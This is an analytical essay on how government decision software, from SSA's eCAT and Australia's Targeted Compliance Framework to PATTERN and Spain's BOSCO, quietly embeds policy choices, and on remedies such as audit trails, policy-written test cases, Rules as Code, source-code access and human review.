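Software can limit the reasons an official gives for a decision even when it leaves every outcome available. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits, and examiners in state offices make the first decision on each claim. In 2009 SSA began rolling out the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) to guide examiners through those decisions. Auditors later compared claims decided with and without eCAT.

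For adults, the law sets out up to five questions, which the examiner must take in order:

1. Is the claimant already doing substantial paid work?
2. Does she have a severe impairment that will last long enough?
3. Does the impairment match or equal one on an official list?
4. Can she still do work that she did in the past?
5. Can she do any other work that exists in the national economy?

The examiner stops as soon as an answer settles the claim. eCAT presented these steps as a series of screens with required fields, then produced a standard explanation of the decision from the examiner's entries. SSA justified the program by saying it would document the examiner's analysis and make sure he considered every relevant policy.

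Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, objects that the program also determined which lines of reasoning were practical to use. If the screens have no place to enter a lawful argument, the explanation omits it, and a judge who later reads the explanation has no reason to ask why. His main example is a software update that stopped examiners from basing a decision on Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, one of the numbered rules SSA uses to decide whether someone can work. SSA changed the program but not the regulation, and Talbert argues that some changes of this kind should go through public rule-making.

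SSA said the update was meant to prevent inadvertent use of the rule. If examiners only ever used the rule by mistake, the update enforced existing law, but if the rule was sometimes the right basis for a decision, the update took away a lawful option. Talbert considers the immigration tool a stronger example because an entire recommendation disappeared from it.

*The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) compares claims decided with and without eCAT, using a random sample of 500 from offices where examiners could decide many cases without a doctor's signature. Examiners who used eCAT approved 39.1% of claims and took 81 days on average, compared with 50.0% and 72 days for examiners who did not. The auditors found 11 instances where the examiner had failed to address a policy issue that applied, such as whether the claimant's account of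 her symptoms was credible, all of them in files made without eCAT.

The gap of eleven percentage points is large, but nobody assigned the claims to eCAT at random. Although the two sets of claims had similar ages and types of case, the examiners or offices that adopted the program early may have differed from the others. The auditors saw the lower figure as a sign of consistency because it was closer to the national average of about 36%, but they did not check whether any of the decisions were correct. The lower figure could mean that eCAT stopped examiners from approving people who did not qualify, or that its screens led examiners to refuse people who did.

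Appeal results are also inconclusive. In a separate sample, mostly from Virginia and Connecticut, appeal officials approved 73.4% of the claims that examiners had handled with eCAT and 65.1% of those handled without it. The higher rate could mean that eCAT led to more wrongful refusals, or that its clearer files helped judges recognise good claims. One judge said that the explanations helped in reaching early favourable decisions. Just over half of the judges and attorneys who responded considered the explanations an improvement. One respondent complained that the "cookie-cutter approach" made it too easy to give quick answers without much comment.

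### Data that stand in for the legal fact

By law, these decisions depend on facts such as need or income, which software usually cannot observe. Developers therefore replace each fact with a substitute measure, which is a quantity the software can read. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used a person's average fortnightly income over the year in place of what they had earned each fortnight.

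South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how a substitute measure that looks reasonable can fail. The government created the grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, whom it estimated at about 18.3 million. It pays 370 rand (about US$23) a month. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, writes on allAfrica that the grant agency verified people's lack of income by automatically checking their bank accounts and government databases.

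One test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. Suppose an unemployed man's sister sends him 500 rand to buy medicine for their mother. He has no more income than before, but the deposit makes it look as though he does. A loan from a friend has the same effect. A caseworker could ask him what the money was for. The check can also miss income, because a man paid in cash may have no deposits. The databases also contained errors and old records that probably showed people as employed when they were not.

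In this case the government authorised the substitute in writing. Regulations from April 2022 provided for the bank and database checks, required people to apply online, and in many cases treated the automated result as final. The checks were meant to identify who was eligible, and interviewing 18 million people about a payment of 370 rand would cost a great deal. That cost is a reason to use bank records to find applicants who need to be questioned, but a much weaker reason to refuse people because of a deposit nobody has asked them about.

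The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rand. Gaffley attributes the fall to the updated digital process. The bank checks cannot account for all of it, since the online-only rule would also have kept people out, and some recipients may have found work as the pandemic eased. The figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

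The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants began a court challenge to the system in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the case was still waiting for a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal.

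A substitute measure can also be accurate as a number and still misrepresent the fact it stands for. Optum sold American health providers a tool that used the cost of patients' past care to identify those with the most complex medical needs. Cost is convenient because providers and insurers already record it, and the tool did not use race. But as The Markup explains, less is spent on chronically sick Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because of poorer access to care, so the tool treated the Black patients as healthier. Researchers found that correcting this would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5.

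### Scores cut into categories

Once software has produced a score, someone has to decide which scores lead to which outcomes. In Arkansas, nurses scored many of a person's abilities from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). For some people, a score of 3 instead of 4 on any of a few items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. Fries answered that there will always be people at the margin, which is true of any system that sorts people into groups, but the state decided how many hours separated one group from the next. A nurse free to set the hours could have given someone on the border an amount in between.

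The US Justice Department's PATTERN tool scores prisoners on how likely they are to return to custody or face another arrest after release. Cut-offs divide the scores into categories such as "minimum" and "low" risk. When COVID-19 reached the prisons in 2020, the department decided to give priority for home confinement only to people in the minimum category. Gerchick, Buskey and colleagues, who are researchers and lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, argue that the people who build and use such tools make policy through choices that look like mathematics.

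The usual justification for risk tools is that data will improve on human judgement. Claims that PATTERN is accurate and racially neutral have relied on a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person who returned to prison had a higher score than a person who did not.

AUC does not reflect where the cutoff for minimum risk is set. Suppose six prisoners have scores of 5, 10, 15, 25, 30 and 40, and the ones with 15, 30 and 40 later return to prison. Pairing each person who returned with each person who did not gives nine pairs. The person who returned has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If minimum risk means a score below 20, three of the six prisoners qualify for home confinement. If it means a score below 8, only one does. The AUC is 0.89 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores.

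AUC also cannot show that a tool is racially neutral. If a second group of six prisoners behaved exactly like the first but the tool gave each of them 10 more points, it would rank them in the same order, so the AUC within the group would still be 0.89. But with the cut-off at 20, only one of them would qualify, compared with three in the first group, even though half of each group returned to prison.

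The cut-off also implies a judgment that statistics alone can't settle: how many people it is acceptable to keep in prison unnecessarily to prevent one return. Suppose the score were simply the percentage chance that someone returns. If the department keeps ten people in prison who each have a 10% chance, on average nine of them would not have returned. This makes sense only if preventing one return is worth keeping those nine in prison. If the department also keeps people with a 5% chance, preventing one return has to be worth keeping nineteen people in prison who would not have returned.

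According to Gerchick and colleagues, the Justice Department secretly changed the threshold for minimum risk so that far fewer people would qualify. Imprisonment is more dangerous during a pandemic, which is a reason to raise the cut-off and let more people qualify instead.

Every sorting tool needs a cut-off, even one that only picks which cases go to a person, and officials who decide by hand apply unstated cut-offs of their own. A defender of PATTERN could rightly make both points, but Gerchick and colleagues object mainly to who sets the cut-off and how openly, and they want the people it affects to have a say. If the department publishes the number used in a program, it is easier to debate than an official's private sense of who is dangerous.

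## Why implementation choices are hard to see, and how to expose them

Most implementation choices are never published, though usually nobody set out to hide them. This makes them harder to dispute than a published cut-off.

### Where the choices disappear

Private vendors usually build the software that agencies use, and they treat the source code as their own property. Citron notes that neither Colorado nor Texas had published the code of its benefits system. The agency itself may not know what its software does. Arkansas officials, for example, did not know that their vendor's version left out diabetes. Governments also choose to withhold software. Australia has withheld the algorithm behind its aged care assessments.

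An agency that understands its software can still change policy unnoticed if it treats the change as technical. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments before it amends a regulation, but it can change a setting with just a software update. ICE removed the option to recommend releasing detainees this way, and SSA used an eCAT update to block one of its disability rules.

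A claimant might still work out what had happened if her letter explained the decision, but Colorado's system reported only "Eligibility Denied", without indicating whether the obstacle was income, living arrangements or a family relationship. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Caseworkers could not reconstruct a case either, because the system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. According to Citron, the designers could have included an audit trail and chose not to.

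The woman who earns 230 a week would have the same trouble. In a month with five Fridays, she gets a letter refusing payment because her income is over the limit, though her weekly wage is the same as last month, when the agency did pay her. She may suspect a mistake, but she has no reason to think the decision depends on how a month is defined.

If someone appeals an agency's decision, the judge will mostly rely on the agency's record, and software like eCAT may have left lawful arguments out of that record.

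### From "must" to "may"

An agency can also overlook an implementation choice it is responsible for. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies, reconstructs how this happened in one system.

Australia pays income support to unemployed people on condition that they search for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since July 2018 it has enforced these conditions through the Targeted Compliance Framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. For most people, a private employment service provider sets the tasks and records any they fail to complete. A separate agency, Services Australia, makes the payments and decides on penalties.

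A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether she can meet her requirements. If it finds that she can, she enters the "Penalty Zone". There, her first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her a week's payment, and her second costs two weeks. Her third cancels the payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

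The software carried out only the last step. A Services Australia officer talked to the job seeker and decided whether she had a reasonable excuse. If the officer thought she did not, he recorded the failure, and the software immediately cancelled her payment. This matched the law at the time, under which the decision-maker "must" cancel in those circumstances.

An amendment on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". An officer who found no reasonable excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. But nobody changed the software, so recording a failure still triggered a cancellation. The Ombudsman concluded that these cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion Parliament had created.

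The agencies kept some human review of these cases. Officers investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and overturned 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Common reasons were illness and confusion about the time or place of an appointment. But the officers considered only whether the job seeker had an excuse, because neither the software nor their instructions prompted them to ask anything further.

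### How two agencies missed one word

DEWR had drafted the amendment itself. Its policy team knew that software cancelled the payments and assumed that the legal team knew this too, while the legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would do. Either team could have prevented the failure by checking its assumption with the other. DEWR later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

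Services Australia came close to asking that question. On 23 April 2021, after seeing a draft of the bill, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. The government introduced the bill a month later, and this amendment was only a small part of it.

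DEWR was probably sincere about what it intended, but Parliament had enacted the word "may". The explanatory memorandum made matters worse by describing a broad new flexibility while also indicating that processes would stay the same.

Quality checks missed the fault for much the same reason. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the agency's own description of what a program should do, and the agencies had not updated their procedures for the new law. Services Australia did check whether legislation supported each decision, but it believed automatic cancellation was lawful.

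Ordinary bugs were easier to find, but slow to fix. In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff discovered that the system was keeping some people in the Penalty Zone for too long. That error and a similar one affected 1,165 people, and DEWR released the fixes only in August and September 2023. The fixes caused another error, which led to 99 wrong penalties. Nobody at DEWR wanted the software to behave this way, but DEWR did want the automatic cancellations, so nobody there reported those as a fault.

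### What happened after the discovery

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR about something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. The head of the department paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but thought DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. By continuing, DEWR left job seekers to bear the consequences if the cancellations proved unlawful.

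DEWR did not announce the pause at the time, and the secretary first explained it publicly in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still writing to tell people that their next failure could end their payment.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

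DEWR decided to compensate only the people who would have kept their payment if someone had applied the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation, averaging about A$1,440, in 651 cases, or roughly two-thirds of the people affected. By the department's own assessment, then, applying the discretion would usually have changed the decision. The estimate is rough because reviewers judged old cases from incomplete records. The Ombudsman thought the approach unfair because people had to find evidence from up to three years earlier to correct an error the agencies had made.

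These 964 people may be a small part of the problem. The Ombudsman also noted concerns about a different power, used to cancel payments when people do not reconnect with their provider within four weeks. It cited a Guardian article on an analysis that put the number of illegal cancellations at more than 300,000.

The government has since announced A$44 million to repair the system, most of which will pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). DEWR's current secretary, Duggan (2026), said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until safeguards, including human involvement, were in place. He also described a new protocol that sets out what each agency must do when legislation changes. DEWR says cancellations for failing to reconnect restarted on 26 October 2026,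 and the remaining powers should follow in early 2027.

The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, covering matters such as fair procedure, transparency and freedom from bias. More than four years later, the framework was still a draft.

### Citron's argument about due process

American administrative law has two main ways of preventing arbitrary decisions. When an agency decides about one person on the facts of her case, due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitles her to notice and a chance to be heard. An agency making a rule for thousands of people doesn't have to hear each of them, but it usually has to publish the proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two tax cases from Colorado, in 1908 and 1915.

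Citron argues that automated systems both make rules and apply them to individual cases, without the safeguards that normally cover each. A programmer who changes a rule while coding it has made a new rule, but the public cannot see it and so cannot comment on it. The software then applies that rule to individuals, whose notices and hearings give them little chance to discover it.

She illustrates this with a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who receives food stamps. After losing her apartment, the woman stayed with her sister for two weeks and then ended up on the street. Federal law can treat someone as homeless during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in another person's home, and homelessness can increase the allowance. The system concludes that the woman is not homeless, and she has no way to find out why. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, in which case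 she needs a hearing about the facts, or a programmer may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives, in which case the public should have had a chance to object to the rule.

An expert could examine the code and explain it at a hearing, but Citron expects courts to refuse this because of the cost. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh a person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the expense of extra procedure. Suppose an expert charges 20,000 to find out how the program in the invented example defines a month. The woman who earns 230 a week loses 800 a year under the calendar definition, so the fee looks far too high to a court that considers only her case. But if the definition is wrong and 1,000 people are in her position, correcting it is worth 800,000 a year to them, and the expert has to be paid only once.

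Citron argues that a programmer's mistake can count as a rule even if nobody meant to make one, because courts look at what agencies actually do. One federal appeals court found that an agency had turned a mere policy statement into a rule by following it in about 292 of 300 cases. A harder problem for her is that agencies may clarify existing law without inviting comments, and a definition of "month" could count as clarification. She acknowledges this exemption but replies that closed code makes it hard to tell whether it applies.

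Public rule-making is also slow. If Colorado had needed to invite comments on each of its 900 corrections, the women wrongly denied cancer treatment by the system would have waited even longer. Citron's argument is most convincing for changes that move the software away from the published law. Agencies need a much faster way to fix software that already departs from it.

### When should design count as a rule?

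Talbert proposes a narrower test, under which a system's design may count as a rule only if three conditions hold. Officials must be required to use the system for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests. The design must limit the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across cases. It must also shape the official record that courts use to review the decisions.

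When a system meets the test, Talbert wants the agency to disclose the features that structure decisions, such as the order of the questions and the answers that close off later questions. He also wants the agency to consider whether any substantial change requires public notice and comment. He does not demand source code, and he excludes small changes to screens or thresholds that make no material difference to the options or outcomes.

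The test would catch the removal of ICE's release option, but it might not catch the definition of a month. That definition imposes one of two defensible readings on everyone and costs the woman earning 230 a week a third of her annual payment. It meets Talbert's second condition if choosing a definition counts as limiting a line of reasoning, which it probably should, given the effect.

The Australian case shows a larger gap in Talbert's proposal. Under American law, the system would probably have met all three conditions, because officers had to use it and could not record a failure without cancelling the payment. But the proposal calls for public comment when an agency modifies its software, and DEWR's error was failing to update its software when the law changed. Agencies would also need a duty to re-examine their software whenever the law changes.

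### Tracing each line to the law

An agency could keep a log that links every coded rule to the provision it implements, the version of that provision and the person who approved the interpretation. When Parliament amended the section on cancellations, staff could have searched such a log to find the line of code that cancelled payments, but someone would still have had to compare that line with the word "may" in the section.

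The log can also reveal omissions. If no code or staff instruction corresponds to a provision, the developers may have forgotten it, as could easily happen to the hardship clause in the invented example. But a link to a provision does not show that the code implements it correctly, since the calendar program and the converting program would both cite the same income limit.

An audit trail for individual cases could show the woman earning 230 a week that the program had counted five paydays, which would give her enough to dispute the definition, but it would not reveal an option that the program never evaluated.

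Even routine maintenance records can be informative. Citron found Colorado's wrong rules in the notes that accompanied each software update. Those notes covered only errors the state had already noticed, but they revealed far more than the notices it sent to claimants.

### Test cases written by policy staff

Policy staff can write test cases before the developers start, each describing an invented claimant and the correct decision. To write one for a woman earning 230 a week in a month with five Fridays, they have to decide what counts as a month. People with the authority to make that choice then make it, and the test records what they decided.

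Testing can be simple. Citron reports that a 2007 audit of the Texas benefits system used six test cases for food stamps, and the system got four wrong. Although six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, the results were enough to show that the state shouldn't have expanded the system yet.

This method's weakness is that people write tests only for the situations they think of. The missed morning appointment would have been an excellent test of the Australian software, which had no way to record the failure and continue the payment. But DEWR's policy staff believed that nothing had changed, so they had no reason to write that test. Welfare lawyers or officers who handle appeals might have written it, which is a reason to let them contribute tests. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that testing start from the legislation and be repeated after every change to a system. The Australian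 agencies also needed to test after the law changed.

### Drafting law and code together

Rules as Code moves some of this work to the drafting stage of the law. In its more ambitious form, legal drafters, policy staff and programmers write the legal text and the code together, and the government publishes both. New Zealand's government tried this in its 2018 Better Rules project. Outsiders can run their own cases through published code, and agencies and charities do not each have to interpret the law themselves.

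The main benefit may come from the drafting. If DEWR had asked a programmer to code "may cancel" in 2021, she would have had to ask who decides and when, because a program cannot execute "may". The policy and legal teams would have had to answer her before the bill reached Parliament.

However, publishing official code doesn't guarantee that the agency uses it. A vendor's program may differ from the published version, and only comparing their results would show this. The official code can also be wrong, and its status might make staff less willing to question it. Drafters who want law that is easy to code may also prefer "must" to "may". Claimants would then lose the benefit of official discretion through an open change in the law, rather than by accident when the law is coded.

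### What public registers leave out

Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first governments to publish registers of the algorithms they use. Canada released a federal register of AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. The entries include details such as each system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and capabilities.

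A register like this lets a journalist or lawyer find out that a system exists and whom to ask about it. But Das and colleagues found that it obscures the human discretion and training needed to run the systems, and how staff deal with uncertain results. They argue that the register presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as decision-making that people can contest. However, Canadian departments use 86% of the systems internally, and many of these may not decide anyone's case. The study also examined only the register's entries, so it cannot show how staff use the systems.

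Registers depend on definitions too. The Australian software followed fixed rules, so an official might reasonably have left it out of a register of AI. If the official had included it, an accurate entry could have read "cancels payments after an officer records a failure", which would have alarmed only a reader who knew the law had changed. An agency may also leave systems out, as New Zealand's social security ministry seems to have done when it listed two automated processes on its website.

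### Access to source code in Spain

BOSCO, a program owned by the Spanish government, checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for transparency, found that BOSCO was denying the discount to some people who were entitled to it, and requested the source code in 2018. The government refused. In 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release the technical specification and test results but not the code, citing intellectual property. Two courts then ruled against Civio.

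On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overturned those rulings and recognised Civio's right to the source code. It decided that neither intellectual property nor security automatically outweighed the public's interest in understanding how a program works when it affects social rights. The court also thought that openness could improve security, because the government would take more care and outsiders could find weaknesses.

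Source code is the most direct evidence of an implementation choice. Anyone who can read it can find the line that defines a month, if the definition is in the code and not in a separate table of settings. But the published code may not be the version in use, and in Arkansas the problem was the choice of version. Code also takes effort to read. An analyst told Citron that deciphering Colorado's program would be slow and expensive even if the state published it. This objection is much weaker now that language models can read and explain large programs.

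Agencies also worry that people will game a system they understand. This objection is mostly unpersuasive for eligibility rules, since people can already read in the law what they need to qualify. A casual worker who knew about the calendar definition could ask her employer to delay a payment until the first of the next month, but a well-advised person can do the same with any published rule. The objection is much stronger for software that selects people for fraud investigations, because fraudsters could avoid the patterns it flags.

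The American government used a similar argument about the "No Fly" list, which airlines check before letting people board. It cited national security when it refused to release the list or the method for matching names. Citron reports that more than half of the tens of thousands of matches sent to the government's screening centre between 2003 and January 2006 identified the wrong person. Secrecy may still have been justified, but it prevented travellers from helping to find the errors. Citron also suspects that officials would investigate the software if a terrorist got through but not if it stopped a four-year-old, as happened in 2005, so only the first kind of error would get corrected.

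### Proof without disclosure

Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues tried to avoid this conflict in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and propose cryptographic methods that let an agency prove it followed a fixed procedure without revealing the procedure.

First, the agency publishes a commitment to its program. This is a string of characters calculated from the program. Nobody can read the program from it, and the agency cannot later substitute a different program without detection. The agency makes a similar commitment to the facts it used in each case. When it announces a decision, it also issues a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed program, given the committed facts, produces the announced result, and reveals nothing else. A claimant can have the proof checked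 without seeing the program or anyone else's data. A court or auditor can privately inspect the program and confirm that it matches the commitment.

This would reveal whether an agency had secretly used different rules for different people or changed its program after the fact. It also addresses much of the concern about gaming and security, because the program stays private. But the agency has to design its system with these proofs in mind, and producing them takes extra computation. Adding them to an old benefits system with thousands of intersecting rules would be expensive.

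The proof also does not establish that the facts are true or that the rules are lawful, so somebody with access to the program still has to compare it with the law. In Australia, DEWR could have proved to each of the 964 people that the software had treated them the same as everyone else. Random checks of decided cases would have had a better chance of finding the fault, but only if the reviewers had checked the cases against the amended Act rather than the agencies' instructions.

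## What human reviewers add to a decision and what they cost

Reviewers do more than check decided cases against the law. A caseworker who handles claims does several other kinds of checks, mostly out of habit, and an agency that replaces him with software may not notice that these checks have stopped.

### The work inside a review

The most familiar thing human reviewers add is facts that the form has no place for, such as the arrears that pushed a claimant's income to 1,040. These facts can change many outcomes. Australian officers overturned more than a quarter of the failures reported in the Penalty Zone after talking to the job seekers.

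A reviewer can also discover that the agency's data are wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a borrower who tells a loan officer about a mistake in her credit file. If she applies through an automated system, she may have nobody to tell. Over twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud because they believed records from flawed software over what the postmasters said. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a paper on judicial discretion, lists errors in data and unusual facts among the reasons to let a person override an algorithm.

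A rule can defeat its own purpose even when the facts are complete and correct. Hartzog and colleagues trace this problem back to Plato, who argued that no law can be best for everyone because people and their actions differ too much. The income limit in the invented example is meant to reserve the payment for people with little money. A claimant whose employer paid her late had even less money than usual while she waited, so it makes little sense to refuse her because the arrears arrived. A caseworker only has to recognise this when reviewing her claim, but software will handle it correctly only if a programmer foresaw it.

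Caseworkers also give reasons for their decisions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that organisations demand reasons from officials because people are inscrutable and prone to error, not because anyone expects an accurate report of their thoughts. A stated reason gives the claimant something to dispute. When software decides, the decision can seem "to be made by no one", whereas a letter that names the caseworker tells the claimant who has to answer for the decision.

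Caseworkers see many files, so they can also notice recurring errors, while a claimant usually knows only her own case. Staff in New Zealand spotted the Winter Energy error this way. An official who approves whatever the software recommends does almost none of this work.

### A limit on the number of penalties

An agency's staff also limit how many adverse decisions it can make. Suppose the invented agency has 20 caseworkers who investigate overpayments and can each finish six cases a day. In a year of 220 working days, they can impose at most 26,400 debts. If one debt in twenty is wrong, they wrongly charge 1,320 people, but the early complaints arrive while most of the later cases are still undecided. A program with the same error rate could charge all 1,320 people in one morning, before any of them had complained.

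The speeding experiment shows how much automation can expand enforcement. Hartzog and colleagues report that an automated system could have issued more than 500 tickets for the hour-long drive, on a route with at most two police cars on any day and often none. They argue that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should keep some inefficiency in another. If cameras detect every violation, for example, an officer might still have to decide on each ticket.

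This is a crude way to protect people. It spares the guilty along with the innocent, and it also limits the decisions people want, since the same 20 caseworkers can approve only so many claims. Legislators could instead specify which violations deserve a penalty. But an agency can buy software without anyone reconsidering the old assumption that enforcement would be patchy.

### Depending on the official one happens to get

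The strongest argument for replacing human reviewers is that they disagree with each other. Over about six years in San Francisco's immigration court, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%, according to TRAC (2025), a research group that analyses US government data.

That range overstates the disagreement, because the judges heard different kinds of cases. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) notes that denial rates also depend on applicants' nationality, whether they have a lawyer, and current policy. In the same report, three-quarters of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026 denied a larger share at the end than at the beginning, by an average of 33 percentage points. Changes in policy and in the cases explain some of this increase, but these judges do not seem to have applied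 one fixed standard.

American disability benefits provide a better measurement. According to ThinkAdvisor's *RAND Analyst* (2012), Nicole Maestas, an economist then at the research organisation RAND, told a congressional subcommittee that examiners' approval rates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points after adjusting for claimants' characteristics, such as age and type of health problem. If the average rate is 36%, roughly the national figure in the eCAT audit, examiners one standard deviation below and above average approve 30% and 42% of claims, respectively.

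Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, estimated that 23% of applicants were on the margin of getting benefits, meaning a stricter or more lenient examiner could change the outcome. Employment among these applicants would have been 28 percentage points higher if they had not received benefits.

Detailed rules reduce this variation but don't eliminate it. Dutch disability assessors use a partly automated calculation of what an applicant could still earn, but they can intervene in it. *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* (Garcia-Gomez, 2023) found that applicants on lower wages benefited from these interventions on average, but that their results also depended more on which assessor they got.

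Discretion can also let prejudice affect decisions about people with the same algorithmic score. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how this happened in Kentucky, where judges ignored such recommendations more often for Black defendants and a tool meant to reform bail did not increase releases overall. The same paper describes a risk tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences, but there judges used their discretion to depart from it often enough to prevent some of that harm.

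Human review is also slow. The subcommittee that heard Maestas was investigating large caseloads, long waits and reports of staff burnout. Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) measured how waiting affects later employment by comparing applicants who were assigned by chance to faster and slower examiners. An extra 2.1 months of waiting reduced the share of applicants who later did substantial paid work by 0.36 percentage points. This effect was small but lasted for years, and the estimate does not include the hardship of waiting without an income.

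### The same number of errors, on different people

A program can make as many errors as the caseworkers it replaces but distribute those errors very differently. Suppose 10,000 people qualify for the invented payment of 200 a month, and the agency decides every claim again each month. Of the 10,000, 500 are casual workers who work one week a month and earn 600 for it. Suppose also that the law now clearly counts only money received during the month.

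The converting program treats 600 a week as 2,600 a month, so it wrongly refuses all 500 casual workers. It decides the other 9,500 claims correctly, which gives it an error rate of 5%.

The alternative is 100 caseworkers who each wrongly refuse 5% of claims. The agency assigns the claims at random each month, and the errors are independent. The caseworkers also make about 500 errors a month. A claimant has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of getting through the year without a wrong refusal, and less than a one in a thousand trillion chance of being wrongly refused all twelve times.

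| Over twelve months | 100 caseworkers | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | about 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Claimants never wrongly refused | about 5,400 | 9,500 |
| Wrongly refused once or twice | about 4,400 | 0 |
| Wrongly refused 3 to 11 times | about 200 | 0 |
| Wrongly refused every month | almost certainly 0 | 500 |

Claimants lose 1.2 million in total under both the program and the caseworkers. The program handles far more of their claims without error, which is an advantage. But it leaves each casual worker 2,400 short, while hardly anyone loses more than 400 under the caseworkers. A claimant might cover one missed payment by borrowing from a relative but lose their home after missing twelve, so the program probably does more harm.

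The difference grows if people appeal. If all 500 people wrongly refused in one month appeal to a second caseworker, who also errs 5% of the time but independently of the first, the second caseworker corrects about 475 of the refusals. If the agency reruns the program instead, it corrects none.

The caseworkers' errors are arbitrary because they are inconsistent, while the program's are arbitrary because it consistently applies a rule that lacks a good reason. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who drew this distinction, worry that many employers may use the same tool and all reject the same person. They do not think one employer's arbitrary rejection necessarily wrongs an applicant, who can try elsewhere. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes a stricter view, because people expect good reasons for serious decisions even when they have other options. The disagreement matters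 less for public benefits, because a claimant refused by the government usually has nowhere else to apply.

Real caseworkers are less independent than those in the example. They share a manual, training and often prejudices. If the manual defined income wrongly, all 100 of them could refuse the same casual workers. Their errors therefore fall somewhere between the two columns.

### Finding errors and undoing them

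When human reviewers make errors independently, they can decide similar cases differently. If two casual workers with the same pay get different answers, they have evidence that one of the decisions is wrong. If a program makes the error, it gives both workers the same wrong answer, so they can't detect it by comparing their letters.

An auditor who checks decisions against the law may find the program's errors easier to understand than the caseworkers'. A random sample of 100 decisions from either would contain about five errors. The program's five would all involve casual workers, which would help the auditor find the cause, while the caseworkers' five would have little in common. Sampling works less well when the affected group is small. If there were only 50 casual workers, the program could exclude all of them every month and still be right in 99.5% of cases, and a sample of 100 would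 include none of them 61% of the time.

Shared errors are also easier to repair, at least technically. A developer can correct the code for all future claims, and if the agency has kept good records, it can search for every casual worker it refused. The agency would have to reopen every refusal to find the caseworkers' errors.

Correcting a shared error can be expensive because it means admitting that the error affected everyone in the group. A supervisor who corrects one caseworker's mistake does not have to concede anything about other cases. Dedyaev describes MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud and which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Starting it took a single administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

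### Call workers with faulty scores

Whether human review improves decisions depends on what happens when reviewers disagree with the software. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that used county records to estimate the risk that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the score for removal reached 18, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

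A fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

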